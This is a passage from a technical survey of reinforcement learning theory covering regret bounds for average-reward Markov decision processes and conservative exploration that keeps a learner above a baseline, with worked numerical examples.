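where $N$ is the number of visits and $C$ grows like $S$ times a logarithm. The divergence is infinite if $\tilde p$ gives zero probability to a next state that has occurred, so the set excludes such models. In the example, a KL radius of 0.08 gives a set that fits inside the L1 set. Its most favourable distribution is about $(0.69, 0.21, 0.10)$, with an expected value of 7.7 instead of 8.2.

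Talebi and Maillard explain that L1 sets can also make the optimistic model unstable. The model gives all the extra probability to the best next state, so if two states are worth 10 and 9.9, a small change in their values can move all of that probability from one to the other.

KL-UCRL did better than UCRL2 in experiments even over short runs, but for years its best known regret bound was no better. For ergodic processes, Talebi and Maillard proved a bound of order

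$$\sqrt{S\sum_{s,a}\mathrm{Var}_{s,a}(h^*)\,T}+D\sqrt T,$$

up to logarithms, where $\mathrm{Var}_{s,a}(h^*)$ is the variance of the next state's optimal bias. For the machine with both repair options, the two terms are about $1.5\sqrt T$ and $10\sqrt T$, compared with $28\sqrt T$ for UCRL2.

The variance accounts for the factor $\sqrt D$ in the gap between the upper and lower bounds, but not for the extra factor $\sqrt S$. In the hard process behind the lower bound, the biases of the two states differ by about $D/8$, but the process moves between them with a probability of only $4/D$ per step. The variance is therefore about $D/16$, while the UCRL2 analysis allows for errors on the scale of $D$.

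UCRL3, by Bourel and colleagues, replaces the diameter with a separate quantity for each state. The local diameter $D_s$ is the longest expected trip, by the fastest policy, between two states that can directly follow $s$. Up to logarithms, the regret bound is

$$\Big(D+\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}D_s^2L_{s,a}}\Big)\sqrt T,\qquad L_{s,a}=\Big(\sum_{s'}\sqrt{p(s'\mid s,a)\,(1-p(s'\mid s,a))}\Big)^2,$$

where each term of the first sum counts as at least 1. The effective support $L_{s,a}$ is less than the number of possible next states, and it is close to zero when one of them is almost certain.

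The difference is large in a corridor of 100 rooms where the learner chooses a direction and moves one room with probability 0.9. The diameter is 110, but no local diameter exceeds 2.3. The UCRL3 bound is about $129\sqrt T$, compared with $15{,}600\sqrt T$ for UCRL2. It is even below $\sqrt{DSAT}$, which is $148\sqrt T$ here. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the local and global diameters coincide in the hard process.

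UCRL3 also changes the planning step. Extended value iteration includes transitions to every state, even if only a few ever occur, which causes unnecessary exploration. UCRL3 estimates which next states matter for each state-action pair and excludes the very unlikely ones. The resulting policy is only nearly optimistic, but the regret proof still holds.

According to Tossou and colleagues, confidence sets can close the whole gap without prior knowledge. Their algorithm, UCRL-V, uses empirical Bernstein bounds and decides when to end a phase by adding up the relative increases in all the visit counts. A phase ends when one pair's count has doubled, or when ten pairs' counts have each grown by a tenth. But five years later, *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* still described another algorithm, EBF, as the only earlier one with optimal regret, so the claim is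 best treated as unconfirmed. The constants are also so large that for the machine after a billion steps, with $\delta=0.001$, the UCRL-V bound is over five billion, more than the largest possible regret.

### Limiting the span

If the learner knows an upper bound $c$ on $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$, it can discard every plausible model whose optimal bias has a span above $c$. The true model stays in the set on the good event, so the learner is still optimistic, and an error in the transition probabilities now adds regret at most proportional to $c$ instead of $D$.

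REGAL, by Bartlett and Tewari, searches for the highest gain among the remaining models. Its regret is of order $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)S\sqrt{AT}$ if $c$ is close to the true span, but nobody has found an efficient way to carry out the search. Extended value iteration is fast because it can choose the most favourable transitions for each state-action pair separately, but the span depends on all these choices together.

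SCAL, which Fruit, Pirotta, Lazaric and Ortner published in 2018, moves the limit into value iteration. After each iteration it replaces the values $u(s)$ with

$$\min\big\{u(s),\ \min_{s'}u(s')+c\big\},$$

so no state can be worth more than $c$ above the worst one. This is easy to compute and gives the same regret rate as REGAL, but the learner must still know $c$.

Clipping the values this way also solves the problem of the machine with an unreachable "overdrive" state. If overdrive leads straight back to the running state, the true span is below 2, and the learner can set $c=2$. With clipping, the 1.5% probability that UCRL2 still assigned to overdrive after a million visits adds at most 0.03 to the reward per step, and this amount shrinks with more visits. Span-based guarantees can therefore cover weakly communicating processes, whose diameter may be infinite.

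Neither algorithm removes the extra $\sqrt S$. With fixed-length episodes, UCBVI avoids it because its computed values are close to $V^*$. Without resets, the learner needs some other evidence that its computed bias is close to $h^*$. EBF, by Zhang and Ji (2019), uses the rewards collected on trips between states to estimate the differences in bias between them, and keeps only models whose bias fits these estimates. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)SAT}$, the best possible rate. But it must be given a bound on the span, and no efficient method is known for solving the optimisation problems in its planning step.

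### How PMEVI estimates the bias

Boone and Zhang (2024) removed both limitations with PMEVI, short for projected mitigated extended value iteration. PMEVI estimates bias differences from the data, then uses the estimates to modify value iteration in two ways.

The machine shows how the learner estimates the difference in bias between two states. Going from the running to the broken state takes ten steps on average and earns 10. Ten steps at the optimal gain of $5/6$ would earn 8.33, so the trip has a surplus of $5/3$. The trip back takes two steps on average and earns nothing, which is a shortfall of $5/3$. Both numbers equal the difference in bias. The learner doesn't know the optimal gain, so it uses its own average reward instead, and it averages the surpluses and shortfalls over all its trips between the two states.

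Bad actions on the way distort the estimate. After $N$ trips in $T$ steps, the error is at most about

$$\frac{(1+\mathrm{sp}(h^*))\sqrt{8T\ln(2/\delta)}+2B}{N},$$

where $B$ is the amount by which an optimistic gain over $T$ steps exceeds the reward the learner actually received. Since the learner does not know the span, it uses $T^{1/5}$ instead. With $\delta=0.001$ and full repairs throughout, the first part of the error is 0.79 after a million steps and 0.095 after a billion. The second part is exactly 2 if the optimistic gain is still 1 and the average reward is $5/6$, however long the run. That is more than the true difference of $5/3$, so the estimates are useless until the optimistic gain starts to fall.

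### Projection and mitigation

The estimates give an upper limit on $h(s)-h(s')$ for every pair of states. PMEVI also limits the span of $h$ to $T^{1/5}$ and adds any constraints known beforehand. After each iteration, it projects the values by replacing them with the largest ones that satisfy all the limits and don't exceed the old value in any state. If the current values are 5 for the running state and 1 for the broken one, but the difference can be at most 2, the projection lowers the first value to 3. When every pair of states has the same limit, the projection is the same as the clipping in SCAL. Linear programming computes the projection in polynomial time.

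Mitigation limits the effect of favourable transitions within an iteration. Where ordinary extended value iteration uses the largest plausible value of the next state, PMEVI uses

$$\min\Big\{\max_{\tilde p}\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s')u(s'),\ \sum_{s'}\hat p(s')u(s')+\beta(s,a)\Big\}.$$

The term $\beta$ bounds the error that $\hat p$ causes in the expected value of $h^*$. As in UCBVI, an empirical Bernstein inequality for a fixed function gives a limit that depends on the variance of the next state's value but not on the number of states. With 100 states, two actions, a million visits to a pair, a billion steps and values that span 10, the L1 set of UCRL2 can raise the next-state value by 1.0. The Bernstein limit is at most 0.04. (The factor $\sqrt S$ accounts for a ratio of 10, and the rest comes from the constants.)

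Since $h^*$ is unknown, $\beta$ has to be large enough for every function that satisfies the bias limits. Finding the largest variance among these functions is too hard in general, so PMEVI computes an upper bound on it. PMEVI also keeps $\beta$ fixed during planning. If it recomputed $\beta$ for each new $u$, the result could fall when the values of $u$ rise, and the convergence argument would no longer hold.

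Both changes lower the computed values but preserve optimism. Suppose the true model is in the confidence set, $h^*$ satisfies the limits and $\beta$ is large enough. Then one mitigated iteration starting from $h^*$ gives at least $h^*+g^*$ in every state. The function $h^*+g^*$ also satisfies the limits, so the projection cannot lower the values below it. By induction, the optimistic gain is at least $g^*$.

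### Why the rate is optimal without knowing the span

The leading term in the regret of PMEVI is of order $\sqrt{SA\sum\mathrm{Var}(h^*)}$, where the sum runs over all $T$ steps. At first sight each variance could be as large as the square of the span. But if the learner takes an optimal action in state $s$ and $\bar h=\sum_{s'}p(s')h^*(s')$ is the expected bias of the next state, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(h^*)=\Big[\sum_{s'}p(s')h^*(s')^2-h^*(s)^2\Big]+\big(h^*(s)-\bar h\big)\big(h^*(s)+\bar h\big).$$

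Over a long run, the contributions of the first part at consecutive steps almost cancel. By the Bellman equation, $h^*(s)-\bar h$ equals the reward minus the gain, so it lies between $-1$ and 1. If we shift the bias so that its minimum is zero, the second part is at most $2\,\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$. The sum of the variances is therefore of order $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)T$, apart from a correction for suboptimal actions, and the leading term is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)SAT}$.

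The remaining terms depend on how accurate the bias estimates are, which in turn depends on the regret. The proof resolves this circularity with an inequality of the form $B\le b+a\sqrt B$, where $b$ contains the leading term. It implies $B\le b+2a\sqrt b+a^2$. The guess $T^{1/5}$ for the span enters only through $a$, so it doesn't affect the leading rate. It has to be at least the true span, which requires $T\ge\mathrm{sp}(h^*)^5$, or 100,000 steps for a span of 10. With high probability, the regret is then at most of order

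$$\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)SAT}+\mathrm{sp}(h^*)S^{5/2}A^{3/2}T^{9/20},$$

up to logarithms.

The second term grows only slightly more slowly than the first, and its coefficient is much larger. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, calculate that the first term dominates only once $T\ge\mathrm{sp}(h^*)^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$. For the two-state machine this is about $2\times10^{20}$ steps.

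Their own algorithm, FOCUS, resembles UCBVI more than UCRL2. It discounts rewards by a factor $1-1/T$ per step, so that even a reward $T$ steps ahead keeps over a third of its weight. The discounting changes the regret by at most $2\,\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$. At the start of each phase, FOCUS computes values from the estimated transitions with a Bernstein bonus and clips their span at $c$. It repeats this calculation until the values stop changing, so they make full use of the data. If $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$ is known, setting $c=2\,\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)SAT}+\mathrm{sp}(h^*)S^2A$ up to logarithms. Otherwise, setting $c=\sqrt{T/(S^3A)}$ gives the optimal rate, for spans of at least 1, once $T\ge\mathrm{sp}(h^*)^2S^3A$.

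The last column of the table gives the number of steps after which each bound reaches the optimal rate for ten states, five actions and a span of 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | How the span limit enters planning | Span known? | Tractable? | Regret rate | Steps to optimal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGAL | discards models with a larger span | yes | no | $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)S\sqrt{AT}$ | never |
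| SCAL | clips the values in each iteration | yes | yes | $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)S\sqrt{AT}$ | never |
| EBF | discards models that don't fit the estimated bias differences | yes | no | $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)SAT}$ | $10^{17}$ |
| PMEVI | projects the values and limits the next-state term | no | yes | $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)SAT}$ | $10^{64}$ |
| FOCUS, span known | clips the values and adds a bonus | yes | yes | $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)SAT}$ | 50,000 |
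| FOCUS, span unknown | same, with a limit that grows with $T$ | no | yes | $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)SAT}$ | 500,000 |

Some of the difference between the last two rows is unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues prove that without prior knowledge, the lower-order term must grow at least as fast as the square of the span. They use two processes with very different spans and show that no single algorithm can beat this bound on both.

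Span-based bounds also exist for processes with too many states to estimate each transition separately. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear Mixture MDPs of Bounded Span* (Chae, Hong and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in $d$ unknown parameters. It uses clipping to get regret of order $d\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)T}$, which matches the paper's lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm is tractable but needs an upper bound on the span as input.

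### Do the better rates show in experiments?

Boone and Zhang replaced extended value iteration with PMEVI in several existing algorithms, but in short runs on a five-state RiverSwim problem, the regret hardly changed. Most of it came from early in the run, when regret was still growing in proportion to $T$ and the bias estimates were too poor for the projection to have any effect. On a three-state version, giving the learner prior knowledge that each state further upstream had a bias at least $c$ higher than the one before greatly shortened this early period, for suitable values of $c$ up to 2.

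Tighter confidence sets, such as those in UCRL3, have had clearer practical benefits because they shorten this stretch directly. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* replaces the doubling rule with one that makes the regret after a return to exploration logarithmic and keeps total regret as low or lower in practice. However, the tests of PMEVI, like RiverSwim tests in general, involve only a handful of states, so they provide little evidence about large processes.

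### Regret on one particular process

All the rates so far are worst-case rates, which hold for every process of a given size and span. On a fixed process, regret can eventually grow like $\ln T$. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, determine the smallest possible factor in front of the logarithm. They consider consistent algorithms, whose expected regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ on every process in a class. On a communicating process $M$, the expected regret of such an algorithm is at least $K(M)\ln T$, up to terms that grow more slowly, where

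$$K(M)=\inf_{\mu}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}_{s,a}(M,M')\ge1\ \text{ for all confusing } M'.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the sub-optimality gap, and $\mu(s,a)\ln T$ is the number of exploratory visits to the pair $(s,a)$. These visits must enter each state as often as they leave it. A confusing model $M'$ agrees with $M$ on every pair that an optimal policy uses repeatedly, but no optimal policy of $M$ is optimal in $M'$. The KL term measures how much one visit helps distinguish the models.

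Suppose the learner knows the machine's rewards. Half capacity would be as good as a full repair if its repair probability were 0.2 instead of 0.1. The divergence between these probabilities is 0.037, so ruling out 0.2 takes about $27\ln T$ uses of half capacity, each of which adds $1/6$ to the regret. This gives $K(M)\approx4.5$ and a regret of about 94 after a billion steps, compared with about 82,000 for the worst-case rate $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)SAT}$. The figure of 94 is only asymptotic and doesn't bound any algorithm's regret after a given number of steps.

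The machine is ergodic, and researchers had solved the ergodic case long before. In a communicating process, the learner may also have to keep visiting several equally good regions. Suppose again that there are two rooms. Staying in either gives an average reward of 1, with some noise, and crossing gives no reward. A learner that settled in room A would have no regret on this process. But it would also stay there if room B gave an average reward of $1+\varepsilon$, and then its regret would grow in proportion to $T$. Ruling this out takes a multiple of $\ln T/\varepsilon^2$ steps in room B, and since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the number of steps must grow faster than $\ln T$. Boone and Maillard call this co-exploration. It need not add to the leading term of the regret, because the learner can cross rarely and stay for a long time.

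*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* gives an algorithm whose regret matches the lower bound, $K(M)\ln T$, up to slower-growing terms. The algorithm estimates $K(M)$ as it learns, but $K(M)$ can jump when the process changes only slightly. If room B pays $\varepsilon$ less than room A and the rewards have a variance of 1, exploring room B adds about $(2/\varepsilon)\ln T$ to the regret, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to 0. At $\varepsilon=0$, exploring it adds nothing to the leading term. Estimated rewards are almost never exactly equal, even when the true rewards are, so the algorithm has to regularise its estimates before using them. Even for a known process, computing $K(M)$ is in general harder than solving an NP-complete problem, under standard complexity assumptions.

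## What does it mean for a learner to stay above a baseline?

A manager who lets a learner replace an existing ordering rule has to decide which rewards count, what to compare them with and how often to check. These choices are simplest in a bandit, where no action affects what later actions earn. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue. If the current version, the baseline, has mean reward $r_b$ and the learner has chosen actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$, the condition is

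$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}r(a_i)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,t\,r_b\qquad\text{for all }t,$$

here with $\alpha=0.1$. The left side adds up mean rewards, so good or bad luck does not affect it.

### Building and spending a budget

The budget is the left side minus the right. A baseline step adds $\alpha r_b$ to it, because the step earns $r_b$ while the requirement rises by only $(1-\alpha)r_b$. An action with a mean reward below $(1-\alpha)r_b$ reduces the budget.

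The learner doesn't know the mean of a new action, so it has to use the lower confidence limit. Conservative UCB, Wu and colleagues' algorithm, first picks the action with the highest upper limit, as usual. It then calculates what the budget would be if every exploratory action so far, including this one, were worth only its current lower limit. If the result is negative, the learner takes the baseline action instead.

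Suppose $r_b=0.5$ and there is one new action, whose lower limit is 0 before any data arrive. Trying it reduces the learner's margin above the required total by 0.45, and each baseline step adds 0.05, so the learner needs nine baseline steps before the first try. If the lower limit stayed at 0, the learner could explore on one step in ten.

But the lower confidence limit rises with more data, so past tries count for more. Suppose the new action has a mean of 0.6, the observed average is close to 0.6, and the radius after $n$ tries is $3.27/\sqrt n$ (the Hoeffding interval with error probability $10^{-9}$). By this bound, the tries are worth at least $0.6n-3.27\sqrt n$, while the requirement for those steps is $0.45n$. The shortfall is at most $3.27\sqrt n-0.15n$, which peaks at 17.8 after 119 tries. Covering it takes about 357 baseline steps. The shortfall is gone after 476 tries, and the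 learner never needs the baseline again. Each of the 357 baseline steps loses 0.1 compared with the better action, so the total loss is about 36, however long the run continues.

The same calculation works in general. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, start from an exploration algorithm whose regret after $n$ steps is at most $c\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. If the baseline's mean is $\Delta_b$ below the best, exploration needs a budget of at most

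$$\max_n\big[c\sqrt n-(\Delta_b+\alpha r_b)\,n\big]=\frac{c^2}{4(\Delta_b+\alpha r_b)},$$

which doesn't depend on the length of the run. Dividing by $\alpha r_b$ gives the number of baseline steps, and multiplying by $\Delta_b$ gives their cost.

Wu and colleagues also analysed a simpler method, which plays the baseline until the learner has enough budget for all of its later exploration. Their regret bound for this method is about $1/(\alpha r_b)$ times the ordinary bound, or 20 times in the example. Yang and colleagues show that much of this increase comes from building a larger budget than necessary, and that a learner that knows $\Delta_b$ and $r_b$ can build its whole budget at the start with a fixed amount of added regret. Some added regret is unavoidable, however, because in the worst case any algorithm that satisfies the condition has regret of at least order $A/(\alpha r_b)$ with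 $A$ actions.

The baseline's reward can also vary from round to round, as when the best advert depends on the visitor. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) compares the learner's total with the sum of the baseline's expected rewards over the same rounds. In this setting, an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its known features, with unknown weights. The paper's algorithm, CLUCB, finds the weights in its confidence set that give the exploratory actions the lowest total expected reward. This is less pessimistic than assuming the worst weights for each action separately, since the same true weights apply to every action.

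Even so, more of the added regret comes from the lower limits than from the condition itself. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a learner that could check the condition exactly, and its regret was almost the same as that of unconstrained UCB. A real learner can't do this, but it knows the rewards it has already received. Their algorithm, CLUCB2, adds up those rewards and subtracts an allowance for luck, which is smaller than the sum of the separate uncertainties about each action. In a bandit test, this change alone reduced regret by 43%. That figure is from the one case out of 70 in which the full algorithm had the smallest advantage.

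### Four conditions for a process with states

Without resets, a learner chooses policies. In their paper on MDPs, Garcelon and colleagues consider four ways to measure what a policy has earned.

The most direct translation replaces the mean reward of each action with the gain of the policy in use:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}g^{\pi_i}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,t\,g^{\pi_b}.$$

This condition ignores what a policy earns in its first steps. The learner that kept crossing between two rooms earned nothing, but it would satisfy the condition even with $\alpha=0$, because both of its policies had the maximum gain of 1.

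A second condition compares the rewards the learner actually receives with those the baseline would have received. Even the optimal policy can violate it through bad luck. Suppose the learner and the baseline run separate copies of the machine, both running at the start, and both use full repairs, the optimal policy. With probability 0.09, the learner's machine breaks down after the first step and the baseline's does not. The totals after two steps are 1 and 2, which violates the condition for any $\alpha$ below one half. Extra slack of order $\sqrt t$ could allow for luck, but Garcelon and colleagues object that the condition would become looser over time. As a share of the total reward, the slack would shrink, but it would be largest at the start, when a manager is most worried about losses.

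The third condition compares the learner's expected total reward with the baseline's, averaging over everything that might happen to the learner. This accounts for transients and luck, but the learner cannot check the condition, because its expected reward depends on what it would have done in runs with different data, and it sees only one run. It could simulate itself in its estimated model, but that would take enormous computation, and the error in the simulated total would grow with $t$.

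For bandits, Wu and colleagues derive a guarantee in expectation from the high-probability one. If the high-probability condition holds at level $\alpha'$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, then the expected total is at least $(1-\delta)(1-\alpha')$ times the baseline's. With $\delta=0.001$, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.0991 is enough to guarantee 90% of the baseline's total in expectation. The same argument works for fixed-length episodes, because the learner chooses each policy before its episode begins.

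Garcelon and colleagues settle on a fourth condition, which treats the policies that the learner actually used as a fixed list:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_i\,\Big|\,s,\ \pi_1,\dots,\pi_t\Big]\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_i\,\Big|\,s,\ \pi_b\Big]\qquad\text{for all }t.$$

Both expectations start from the same state $s$. The left side is the average total reward from repeatedly running through the same list of policies. Because the list depends on the data, the condition must hold with high probability. A learner can check it by calculating a pessimistic value for each policy on the list, as CUCRL2 does for processes without resets.

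The condition doesn't quite describe the learner's own expected reward. If the learner changed policy because it saw the machine break down, the repeated runs change policy at the same step whether or not the machine is broken.

With fixed-length episodes, the two sides become sums of values. After $k$ episodes from starting state $s$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}V^{\pi_j}(s)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b}(s).$$

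This is the bandit condition with whole policies in place of actions. CUCB-VI, a conservative version of UCBVI, must satisfy it.

### When the baseline does not build budget

Every baseline step adds to the budget in a bandit, but in an MDP it may not if exploration has left the learner in a bad state.

Suppose the operator can run a stress test that earns the usual reward of 1 but always breaks the machine. The test would pass a check of the next reward alone, since that step earns as much as the baseline. The table shows what happens with $\alpha=0.1$ if the learner runs the test once, at step 1, and then follows the baseline of full repairs.

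| Step | Learner's expected reward | Baseline's expected reward | Budget after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.90 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.86 | −0.98 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | −1.04 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.84 | −1.02 |
| 18 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

From step 2 onwards the learner follows the baseline policy exactly, but the budget still falls for three more steps and doesn't return above zero until step 18. To run the test safely, the learner would need a reserve of 1.04 beforehand, and it would need that figure before it had any data on how the test affects the machine.

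With resets, the value of a policy already includes all the consequences of a bad state, so every baseline episode adds to the budget.

### The total or every episode

A cumulative condition lets a learner offset poor performance in some episodes with better performance in others. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires the policy used in each episode to have a value of at least $\gamma$, a threshold set below the baseline's value. This must hold in all episodes simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$.

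Suppose the baseline has value 10, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=9$. A learner whose policies have values 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 5 satisfies the cumulative condition throughout. After six episodes its total is 55, above the required 54. But it violates the per-episode condition, because the sixth policy's value is below 9. Any learner that satisfies the per-episode condition here also satisfies the cumulative one, because if every value is at least 9, so is the average.

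Because the condition applies to each episode separately, a surplus in one episode can't make up for a shortfall in the next. The learner can use only the margin of 1 within each episode, which StepMix does by mixing the baseline with an optimistic policy.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the bandit counterpart, in which each action the learner takes must have an expected reward of at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's. The paper assumes linear rewards, so data on one action also provide information about others. If the actions' rewards were unrelated, a learner that chose one action at a time could never try a new one, because it could not rule out that the new action's mean reward was zero.

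The appropriate condition depends on who bears the loss. A company can offset a bad week against earlier good ones, but if each episode is a different patient, a patient who does badly gains nothing from the good results of earlier patients.

### What the conditions leave out

Li and colleagues argue that their condition is more practical because it can ensure that a robot does not suffer any damage while it learns to walk. A constraint on expected reward cannot ensure this. Suppose a policy completes the walk with probability 0.95, for a reward of 10, and otherwise falls over and earns nothing. Its value is 9.5, which is above the threshold of 9, but the robot falls about once in 20 episodes. All the conditions above that a learner can check constrain expected reward, and even that guarantee may fail with probability up to $\delta$.

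They also don't cover harm that the reward doesn't measure. If the store's reward counts sales and costs but not customers who leave empty-handed, a policy may earn more than the baseline while more customers leave with nothing. Yang and colleagues point out that constrained MDPs use a second reward function for such requirements, whereas a conservative condition applies to the same reward that the learner maximises.

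How strict the fraction $1-\alpha$ is depends on where the reward scale starts. If the baseline earns 0.5 and a bad action earns 0, the action falls short of the 0.45 required when $\alpha=0.1$. Add 10 to every reward and the action earns 10 against a requirement of 9.45, so it passes, although the gap between the two actions is the same. An absolute threshold that moves with the scale avoids this. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) takes another approach and limits the expected cumulative loss relative to the baseline to an amount that grows only logarithmically. By comparison, the fractional requirement with $\alpha=0.1$ and $r_b=0.5$ allows a loss of 500 after 10,000 steps, but only 0.05 after the first.

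Sometimes there is no reward scale, for example when users only say which of two answers they prefer. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that CLUCB's test can then lead to regret that grows in proportion to time. Comparisons only reveal differences in quality, so the learner may never certify how much total quality it has delivered. The paper instead scores each item by its probability of beating the best one available. The best item scores 1/2, so the learner can bound any other item's score from the difference in quality alone. The paper's condition applies to the better of the two items shown, so the other can be arbitrarily bad.

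### Guarantees for the rewards actually received

A company with debts to pay may need a guarantee about its actual income. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) gives such a guarantee for bandits, and it holds with certainty. The paper avoids the problem of bad luck by assuming that the baseline always returns the same known amount $r_b>0$, like a bank deposit, and that other rewards are random but never negative.

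Before each exploratory step, Du and colleagues' algorithm GenCB checks whether the total reward would still meet the requirement if that step gave 0. With $r_b=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, it again starts with nine baseline steps. If the first exploratory step gives 1, the total is 5.5 after ten steps, and the learner can explore twice more whatever rewards follow. If it gives 0, the learner must take nine more baseline steps before exploring again. GenCB counts rewards as soon as they arrive, whereas Conservative UCB can't explore more until its lower limits rise. In Du and colleagues' experiments, GenCB used the baseline less often and had lower regret. Using the baseline adds at most a constant to the expected regret, regardless of the length of the run.

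The baseline's reward may vary if it stays within a known range above zero. Many MDPs have no such baseline. For example, full repairs are the best policy for the machine, but they earn nothing while the repair keeps failing, and a long enough run of failures can use up any budget.

### Checking less often

Garcelon and colleagues adapt CLUCB2 to a condition that has to hold only at regular checkpoints, such as a manager's monthly review. An action is then safe if the learner could still meet the requirement by following the baseline until the next checkpoint. With 100 steps between checkpoints, $r_b=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the learner can try new actions in the first ten steps. Even if all ten earn nothing, following the baseline for the other 90 steps earns 45, which is exactly the requirement. The original condition also guarantees the learner ten tries in 100 steps, but it must take nine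 baseline steps before each one.

If the intervals between checks are long enough, the extra term disappears from the regret bound. This is compatible with the lower bound of Wu and colleagues, which applies even if the only check comes at the end. That bound is the larger of two terms, of order $A/(\alpha r_b)$ and $\sqrt{AT}$, and the second is larger in a long run. However, the learner must know the schedule, because if a check could come at any time, the learner would have to satisfy the condition at every step.

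In an MDP, the learner also has to leave enough time to recover. After the stress test on the machine, the learner would fail a check at any step from 2 to 17, even though it returned to the baseline immediately.

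## How is the baseline guarantee certified in fixed-length episodes?

With resets, every baseline episode adds $\alpha V_b$ to the budget, where $V_b$ is the baseline's value from the starting state. Before an episode starts, the learner still has to estimate the least a new policy might earn in it. CUCB-VI, Garcelon and colleagues' conservative version of UCBVI, computes this from the same estimates and bonuses that produced the policy.

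### The test before each episode

CUCB-VI first plans like UCBVI and obtains an optimistic policy $\pi_k$. It then runs the Bellman recursion a second time, for this policy only, and subtracts the bonus instead of adding it:

$$\underline V_n(s)=\hat r(s,a)-b(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,\underline V_{n-1}(s'),\qquad \underline V_0(s)=0.$$

Here $a$ is the action that $\pi_k$ takes in $s$ with $n$ steps left, so there is no maximum over actions. The result at the starting state is the pessimistic value $\underline V(\pi_k)$.

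Suppose the machine with full repairs only has episodes of three steps, and the estimates happen to be exact. The bonus is 0.05 in the running state and 0.2 in the broken state, which the learner has visited less often. Starting from the running state, the policy's true value is 2.76, its pessimistic value is 2.57, and its optimistic value is 2.95. The pessimistic and optimistic values each differ from the true value by 0.19, the expected sum of the bonuses over the episode. The broken state's large bonus adds little to this sum because the machine is seldom broken in the first three steps.

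As in Conservative UCB, the learner then counts every exploratory policy so far, including the new one, at its pessimistic value. If the learner has played the baseline in $k_b$ of the first $k-1$ episodes, the test is

$$\sum_{j}\underline V(\pi_j)+\underline V(\pi_k)+k_bV_b\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,k\,V_b,$$

where the sum runs over the earlier exploratory episodes. If the inequality holds, the learner plays $\pi_k$, and otherwise it plays the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues assume that $V_b$ is known from historical data.

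Suppose $V_b=10$ and $\alpha=0.1$. Before any data arrive, the recursion gives a negative value, which can be replaced with zero because rewards are never negative. As in the bandit example, the learner must run nine baseline episodes before it first explores. Later, a policy with a pessimistic value of 7 falls 2 short of the required 9 and uses the budget from two baseline episodes. A policy with a pessimistic value of 9.5 adds 0.5 to the budget.

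CUCB-VI discards the transitions it observes during baseline episodes. This simplifies the analysis, because the exploratory episodes then form an ordinary run of UCBVI and its regret bound applies to them directly. The guarantee doesn't require discarding the baseline data, and the version for processes without resets keeps it.

### Why passing the test is enough

The proof first shows that the pessimistic value never exceeds the true one, by induction on the number of steps left. If $\underline V_{n-1}\le V^{\pi}_{n-1}$ in every state, then

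$$\hat r-b+\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\underline V_{n-1}(s')\ \le\ \hat r-b+\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')V^{\pi}_{n-1}(s')\ \le\ r+\sum_{s'}p(s')V^{\pi}_{n-1}(s').$$

The last expression is $V^\pi_n$. The second inequality holds on the good event, where the bonus is at least the error in the estimated reward plus the error that $\hat p$ causes in the expected value of $V^\pi_{n-1}$.

The proof uses a second induction, this time over episodes. Before the first episode, the learner's total and the requirement are both zero, so the condition holds. Suppose it holds after $k-1$ episodes. If the test passes, the learner plays $\pi_k$, and its true total is at least the left side of the test, so the condition holds after episode $k$. If the test fails, the learner plays the baseline, which adds to the budget, so the condition still holds. The good event covers all episodes together, so with probability at least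 $1-\delta$ the learner never violates the condition.

### What optimism contributes

Neither induction relies on $\pi_k$ being optimistic. A learner that proposed policies at random would be just as safe, and its pessimistic values would also approach the true ones as it collected data. But the true values of random policies may be low. If they average 5 in the example with a requirement of 9, each exploratory episode uses the budget from four baseline episodes, no matter how much data the learner has collected.

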